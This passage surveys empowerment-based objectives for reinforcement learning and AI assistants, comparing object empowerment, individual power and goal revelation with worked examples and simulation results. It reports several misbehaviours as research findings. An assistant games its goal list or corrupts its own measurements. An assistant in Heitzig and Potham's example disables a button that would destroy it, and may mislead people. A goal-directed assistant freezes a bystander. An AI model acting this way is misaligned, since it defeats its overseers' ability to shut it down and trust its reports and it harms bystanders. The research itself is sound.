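Designers therefore usually tune the weight by hand. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that bonuses of this kind typically have a single fixed weight, although the choice can strongly affect learning and the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and states. Leibfried and colleagues had already named a changing weight as the most promising next step, and the shrinking bonus that Garg and colleagues use is a simple example.

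A minimum reward is easier to choose than μ because the designer can state it in the units of the task. An owner may well know that a delivery robot can acceptably arrive two minutes late, but is unlikely to know what a bit is worth. But the threshold has to suit every state, and two minutes is a small delay on a long trip and a large one when the robot is already at the front door.

If the purpose of empowerment is to prepare for other goals, no fixed rate μ can be right in every case, because an extra bit is worth much less to an agent that already has 16 reliable doors than to an agent that has one. The value of an extra option also depends on how likely the goal is to change and what might replace it, so a designer with some idea of the possible goals could weight options by their usefulness for those goals instead of by bits.

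## Weighting future states by the goals they serve

The coarsest way to weight an agent's future states by its possible goals is to choose which features of those states count. A finer way is to list the goals the agent might turn out to have (its goal family) and score each state by how well the agent could achieve them from there.

### Choosing which variables count

A designer can restrict which differences the agent's sensors register. Shah and colleagues do this with a sensor matrix C. The final state X is a list of numbers, and the outcome is CX plus noise. Suppose the numbers are a robot's position, its speed and the position of a cup. With a matrix that keeps only the last number, the robot's empowerment is its influence over the cup's position. A matrix that keeps all the numbers gives ordinary empowerment.

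In the earlier example with gains of 3 and 1, an energy budget of 2 gave the agent 2.22 bits. It has 2.12 bits if only the first direction counts and 0.79 if only the second does.

The choice can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the sensor in the three rooms distinguishes outcomes 1 to 4 but registers outcomes 5 to 8 only as "somewhere else". The unreliable room keeps its 0.643 bits, while the three-door room drops from 1.585 bits to zero because all its doors now produce the same sensor reading.

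In *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi measure empowerment over the state of a single object and call this object empowerment. In their main test, a robot on a ten-by-ten grid has to get a can into a waste bin. It can push the can with its body, or first fetch a picker, a tool that holds the can and lets the robot swing it around itself in a single step. The robot loses 1 point per step until the can is in the bin, so an untrained robot can't tell from the reward whether it is making progress. The world is deterministic, so object empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells where the can could end up.

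With a one-step horizon, the score is above zero only in the cells next to the can, so the robot has no reason to fetch the picker. With six steps, the score reaches 4.3 bits next to the picker and 3.6 bits next to the can, because six steps are enough to take the picker to the can and move the can with it. The table shows how long the robot took to learn the task when Rasheed and colleagues added different bonuses to the reward.

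| Bonus | Average number of episodes | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,438 | 3,462 |
| Empowerment over the full state, five steps | 31,003 | 3,803 |
| Object empowerment, six steps | 28,841 | 2,420 |

Both bonuses helped. The gap between them is only weak evidence that restricting the sensor helps further, because it is smaller than the spread between runs and the two bonuses used different horizons.

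Comparing tools makes the case for object empowerment clearer. A broom can push the can but doesn't hold on to it. Over three steps, the robot averages 0.52 bits of influence over the can with the picker, 0.28 with the broom and 0.23 with no tool. Empowerment over the full state is the same for both tools over one step. Over longer horizons it can be higher with the broom, because the robot can leave the can behind, which allows more combinations of tool and can positions. In a second grid, the robot started with one of the tools. Without a bonus, it learned the task in 15,555 episodes with the picker and 52,872 with the broom. Adding object empowerment as a bonus reduced these figures to 11,672 and 37,658.

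Rasheed and colleagues acknowledge that a tool with high object empowerment may be useless for a particular task, because the task may require a state the tool doesn't help reach. The sensor picks out the can as important, but it treats a can in the bin like a can anywhere else.

### Individual power

To weight particular states, a designer needs a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a score for AI assistants that are meant to increase people's power without knowing what those people want. They represent a goal as the set of states in which the person has attained it. For example, the goal "the window is open" is the set of all states in which the window is open.

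The first step is to work out the attainment probability C for each goal. C is 1 if the goal already holds, and 0 if the episode has ended without it. In any other state,

C = γ × average C of the next state

The average depends on a model of how the person would act if she pursued that goal. If γ is 0.9, a goal she is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81.

Heitzig and Potham start from six conditions, such as that C is zero only when the person has no chance of attaining the goal. The conditions leave room for other formulas, and they say openly that they picked the simplest. They then combine the goals into individual power:

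individual power of s = log₂ Σ C^ζ, adding up over the goals in the family

This formula follows from seven further conditions:

- Only the attainment probabilities matter, not which goal has which probability.
- Power rises continuously with each attainment probability.
- A goal that is equally attainable from two states doesn't affect which of them ranks higher.
- Adding an unattainable goal to the family changes nothing.
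- Moving probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Discounting all goals by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.
- If a person is in two unrelated situations at once, and each of her goals combines one goal from each, her power is the sum of her powers in the two.

Under the first four conditions, the ranking must come from a sum in which each goal contributes some function of its attainment probability, C. The sixth condition makes that function a power of C. The seventh requires taking the logarithm of the sum, so that the values of separate situations add. For example, a person with three certain options in one situation and two in another has six combinations, and log₂ 6 = log₂ 3 + log₂ 2.

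The fifth condition, a preference for reliability, requires the exponent ζ to be above 1. Suppose a person can attain one goal with probability 0.4 and another with probability 0.6, and these probabilities then change to 0.1 and 0.9. If each probability is raised to the power ζ, the sum stays at 1 when ζ is 1, rises from 0.52 to 0.82 when ζ is 2, and falls from 1.41 to 1.26 when ζ is one half. The condition requires the sum to rise, which happens only when ζ is above 1. Heitzig and Potham recommend 2.

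They argue that a person who can choose between two certain outcomes has more power than one who can choose between two coin tosses. Empowerment can be 1 bit in both cases, as in the earlier example. With an exponent of 2, the coin tosses' four goals, each with probability 0.5, add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the coin tosses give zero individual power, compared with 1 bit for the two certain outcomes.

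The preference for reliability is open to dispute, though. If all goals are equally likely to come up, a person's average chance of success is the plain sum of the attainment probabilities divided by the number of goals. With eight such goals, someone in the unreliable room succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 25% in a room with two certain doors. Yet with an exponent of 2, the two-door room scores higher, at 1 bit against 0.971. One can defend the higher score on the ground that people can plan around a reliable option, but it doesn't reflect a higher chance of success.

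### Equal and unequal weights in the three rooms

Suppose that each of the eight outcomes in the three rooms is a goal, and that for each goal the agent takes the action most likely to reach it. The exponent is 2, and there is no discount.

| | Lottery room | Unreliable room | Three-door room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable goals | 8 at 0.125 | 4 at 0.7 | 3 at 1 |
| Sum of squares | 0.125 | 1.96 | 3 |
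| Individual power, in bits | −3 | 0.971 | 1.585 |
| The same, if outcome 1 counts five times | −2.415 | 1.971 | 1.585 |
| Empowerment, in bits | 0 | 0.643 | 1.585 |

With equal weights, the rooms rank in the same order as they do by empowerment. In the three-door room the two scores are identical, since the agent can reach every attainable goal there with certainty. The lottery room scores below zero because its eight poor chances together count for less than one certain goal. Heitzig and Potham normally rule out negative scores by requiring every state to belong to some goal, so that the agent has always attained at least one. They drop this requirement when they compare individual power with empowerment, and the scores in the table are also calculated without it.

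The fourth row gives outcome 1 five times the weight of each of the others. This weighting is made up for the three-room example and isn't part of Heitzig and Potham's measure. It ranks the unreliable room first because that room offers the best chance of outcome 1, even though the agent can't attain any outcome there with certainty. Any weight above about 3.1 times the others would also rank that room first.

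Weighting goals unequally violates the first condition, that it doesn't matter which goal is which. Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar change themselves. An assistant could form beliefs about a person's goals as it watches her and replace the plain sum with an average weighted by those beliefs. Before it had any beliefs, the assistant would only preserve her options. As it became more certain, it would turn into an ordinary assistant that serves her actual goal. Kreps's formula and POWER also weight each goal by how much it is worth, while this average weights it only by how likely it is.

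The first condition is also a weaker safeguard than it seems, because choosing the goal family already weights the outcomes. If the family contained five separate goals that outcome 1 attains, such as five kinds of tea that the same kettle makes possible, the scores would be those in the fourth row, and all seven conditions would still hold.

### A chain from attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who doesn't know which goal a person is pursuing but sees everything that happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits that she learns about the goal on average, or the mutual information between the goal and the path that events take. They prove that

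floor set by individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actions ≤ empowerment

Empowerment here is closed-loop and measured over the whole path. The third quantity is the directed information from the person's actual behavior to the path. The proof of the lower bound assumes that all N goals are equally likely, that no path attains more than one of them, and that the person has attained none at the start.

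The floor comes from having the observer always guess the goal that the path attained. Her guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain she can still be when she is right that often. The second step holds because the goal affects the path only through the person's actions, so the path can't reveal more about the goal than the actions do. The last step holds because empowerment is defined as the most information that any way of acting could carry.

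If I is individual power and at least zero, and c = 2^I / N, then

floor = c × I + (1 − c) × log₂ [(N − 2^I) / (N − 1)]

When the goals are the unreliable room's four outcomes and the exponent is 1, c is 0.7 and the floor is 0.643 bits. The room's empowerment is also 0.643 bits, so all four quantities in the chain are equal. With an exponent of 2, the floor drops to 0.192 bits. The floor always rises with individual power, and it reaches log₂ N bits, which completely reveals the goal, when the person can attain every goal with certainty.

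Revelation can fall short of that maximum because two goals lead to the same behavior or because different behaviors produce paths that look alike. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviors, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about the goal.

### Switches and crossed wires

The inequalities don't work in reverse. The board of seven switches shows that a person can have high empowerment without being able to attain any of her goals:

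| | Seven switches | Access to four goals |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment over three steps, in bits | 9 | 3.70 |
| Goal revelation, in bits | 0 | 2 |
| Attainment probability of each goal | 0 | 1 |

Over ten steps, the switches would give the person 30 bits of empowerment and the goals would give her only 5.36 bits, so a longer horizon makes the problem worse. She could use the switches to signal what she wants, but that would reveal at most 2 bits of information, because she has only four goals.

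Individual power gives the right answer in this case if the family contains only her four goals. If every distinct state counts as a goal and there is no discount, individual power equals empowerment over the final states and gives the same wrong answer. The improvement therefore comes from the choice of goals, not the formula.

A second case shows that an outcome can reveal a person's goal without achieving it. A drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It works nine times in ten and otherwise produces nothing. An observer who sees only the drink learns 0.9 bits about what the person wanted. If somebody crosses the wires, so that the tea button makes coffee and the coffee button makes tea, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, because he can work out the goal from the wrong drink. But the person never gets what she wants, so both attainment probabilities fall from 0.9 to zero,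 and the floor falls from 0.531 bits to zero.

This example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same button. Most people would switch after a few wrong drinks, and their attainment probability would return to 0.9. Scrambling does lasting damage only if it is too complicated to learn or keeps changing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that Reddy and co-authors had already seen the problem in interfaces with scrambled keys. Reddy's team favored interfaces through which people give less noisy commands, assuming that confusing interfaces make commands noisier. Calculating individual power requires no assumption about noise, but it does require a model of how the person would react to the scrambling.

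### How often the measures agree

These two cases were built to separate the measures. To see how often the measures disagree in other cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In each state, a person could take one of eight actions, which led to five outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the best action for the goal they had. The exponent was 1.

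The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. Average empowerment was 0.585 bits, average goal revelation was 0.497, and the average floor was 0.274. In 57.8% of the worlds, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation. In 41.8% of the worlds, the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor, and therefore the highest individual power.

These rates are further above chance than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip suggests, because two measures that each picked one of 50 states at random would agree only 2% of the time. The misses were also small, since the state with the highest floor had, on average, more revelation than 96% of the states in its world. Agreement was weaker in larger worlds, where the rank correlation between empowerment and revelation was 0.70, compared with 0.86 in the smallest ones.

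But these worlds make agreement between the measures more likely, because every outcome is one of the person's goals. They include nothing like the seven switches or the crossed wires. The simulation shows that the measures pick similar states when all outcomes matter equally, but not how they compare when only a few matter.

### Whose options count

Shah and colleagues call an agent egoistic if it acts to increase its own empowerment, and altruistic if it acts to increase another agent's. Heitzig and Potham's assistant is altruistic in this sense, as are the assistants described earlier that increase the variety of a person's future states. Such an assistant must be able to identify whose options to count.

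*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies how an assistant affects people it isn't trying to help. In the simulations, a user and a bystander walk to goals on a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. One version of the assistant learns to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps, and another works toward the user's inferred goal. The researchers tested 100 random layouts for each combination of version and abilities, and counted those in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

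| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Works toward the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Increasing the user's empowerment thus lowered the bystander's in 27–56% of layouts. Serving the user's specific goal was worse for the bystander, although the difference is statistically significant only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-directed assistant froze the bystander because his movements got in the way of that goal. The assistant that maximized empowerment assumed the bystander moved at random when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less incentive to stop him. Weighting outcomes by one person's goals therefore doesn't make an assistant safer for other people.

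The causes varied. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes moved them toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have helped the user. An assistant acting at random would sometimes have moved it, so the percentages include cases in which the assistant failed to help as well as cases in which it did damage. A five-by-five grid is also cramped, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in an office or a hospital.

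The simplest remedy is to maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this on 110 more layouts. The original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The new assistant left the bystander with more empowerment than the original had in 52% of those 106 layouts, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user attained fewer goals. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and see no obvious way to decide whose options should count for more.

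Heitzig and Potham answer that question with a formula that protects people who have little power:

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), adding up over the people

The larger ξ is, the more the total depends on the least powerful person. With ξ at 2, raising three others from 1 bit each, however high they go, can't justify taking one person from 1 bit to zero. Heitzig and Potham concede that this may seem extreme but defend it on the grounds that everybody has certain minimal rights. Their paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show whether the formula would have protected the bystander on Yang and colleagues' grids.

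### Who chooses the goals, and who models the person

A designer could avoid these choices if plain empowerment were good enough. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay, argues that gaining power is a useful intermediate aim for nearly all final goals. This argument is reasonable for an agent whose own goals are too distant to plan for directly, but weaker for an assistant, which may increase a person's empowerment by giving her switches she has no use for. People also want some things, such as fun, for their own sake, even when those things don't give them more options.

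Weighting states by the goals they serve requires a list of goals. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving it from what language models have learned about human goals in general, so that the assistant doesn't need data about the particular person. They also require every state to belong to at least one goal, so that no part of the world goes uncounted. This is a weak safeguard, because a single goal that covers everything would satisfy it. Treating every state as a goal, with no separate list, is worse because it brings back the problem with the switches.

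An assistant that can influence the list of goals can also game it. Adding easy goals raises the score, while leaving out unattainable ones has no effect because they add nothing to the sum. In the three-door room, splitting "be behind the third door" into eight trivial variants would raise individual power from 1.585 to 3.32 bits without giving the agent any new options. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can game the goal family in this way and leave the solution to a separate paper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), an earlier paper on measures of this kind, warns that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models of the world. Heitzig and Potham extend the warning to the choice of goals and want independent researchers to look for such failures. Fixing the list before the assistant starts to learn would prevent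 it from gaming the list, though someone would still have to choose the goals.

Attainment probabilities also depend on the assistant's model of the person, which can be an advantage. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is 7.4 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other single option. With six options she gets what she wants 60% of the time, and with twenty only 28%. Individual power with an exponent of 2 is highest at about six options, whereas empowerment rises with every option added. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order one time in ten. Asking her to confirm once raises the attainment probability from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly, because she may also make a mistake when she confirms.

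A wrong model of the person can undo these gains. If the assistant believed that the same person was 55 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any other option, it would offer her about 54 options, and she would get the right one only 12% of the time. Heitzig and Potham's assistant limits such damage by choosing higher-scoring actions more often instead of always choosing the highest-scoring one. Empowerment has the same problem even though it leaves out the model, because it has no term for mistakes and so in effect assumes that the person never makes any.

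Records of what people do provide a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation from just two figures: the share of cases in which people attain the goal they pursue, and the share in which they would attain a randomly chosen goal by accident. If these are 70% and 25%, the bound is 0.643 bits. It also works when one path can attain several goals, but it requires knowing which goal each person was pursuing. The bound also rises when people succeed less often than chance, as they do with crossed wires, so a high bound is reassuring only if the success rate is also high. They recommend using it for monitoring and not for training, because a system rewarded for its own measurements would learn to corrupt them.

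Even an accurate model can lead to behavior that people may not want. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the assistant can disable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In most versions it disables only the button that would destroy it, because losing the assistant would permanently reduce the power of the person it helps. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the assistant might mislead people about how others will behave, if false beliefs would help those people attain their goals. They leave open whether this is undesirable, because the assistant would do it only when it increases people's total power. But that total depends on the same goal family and the same model of the person.
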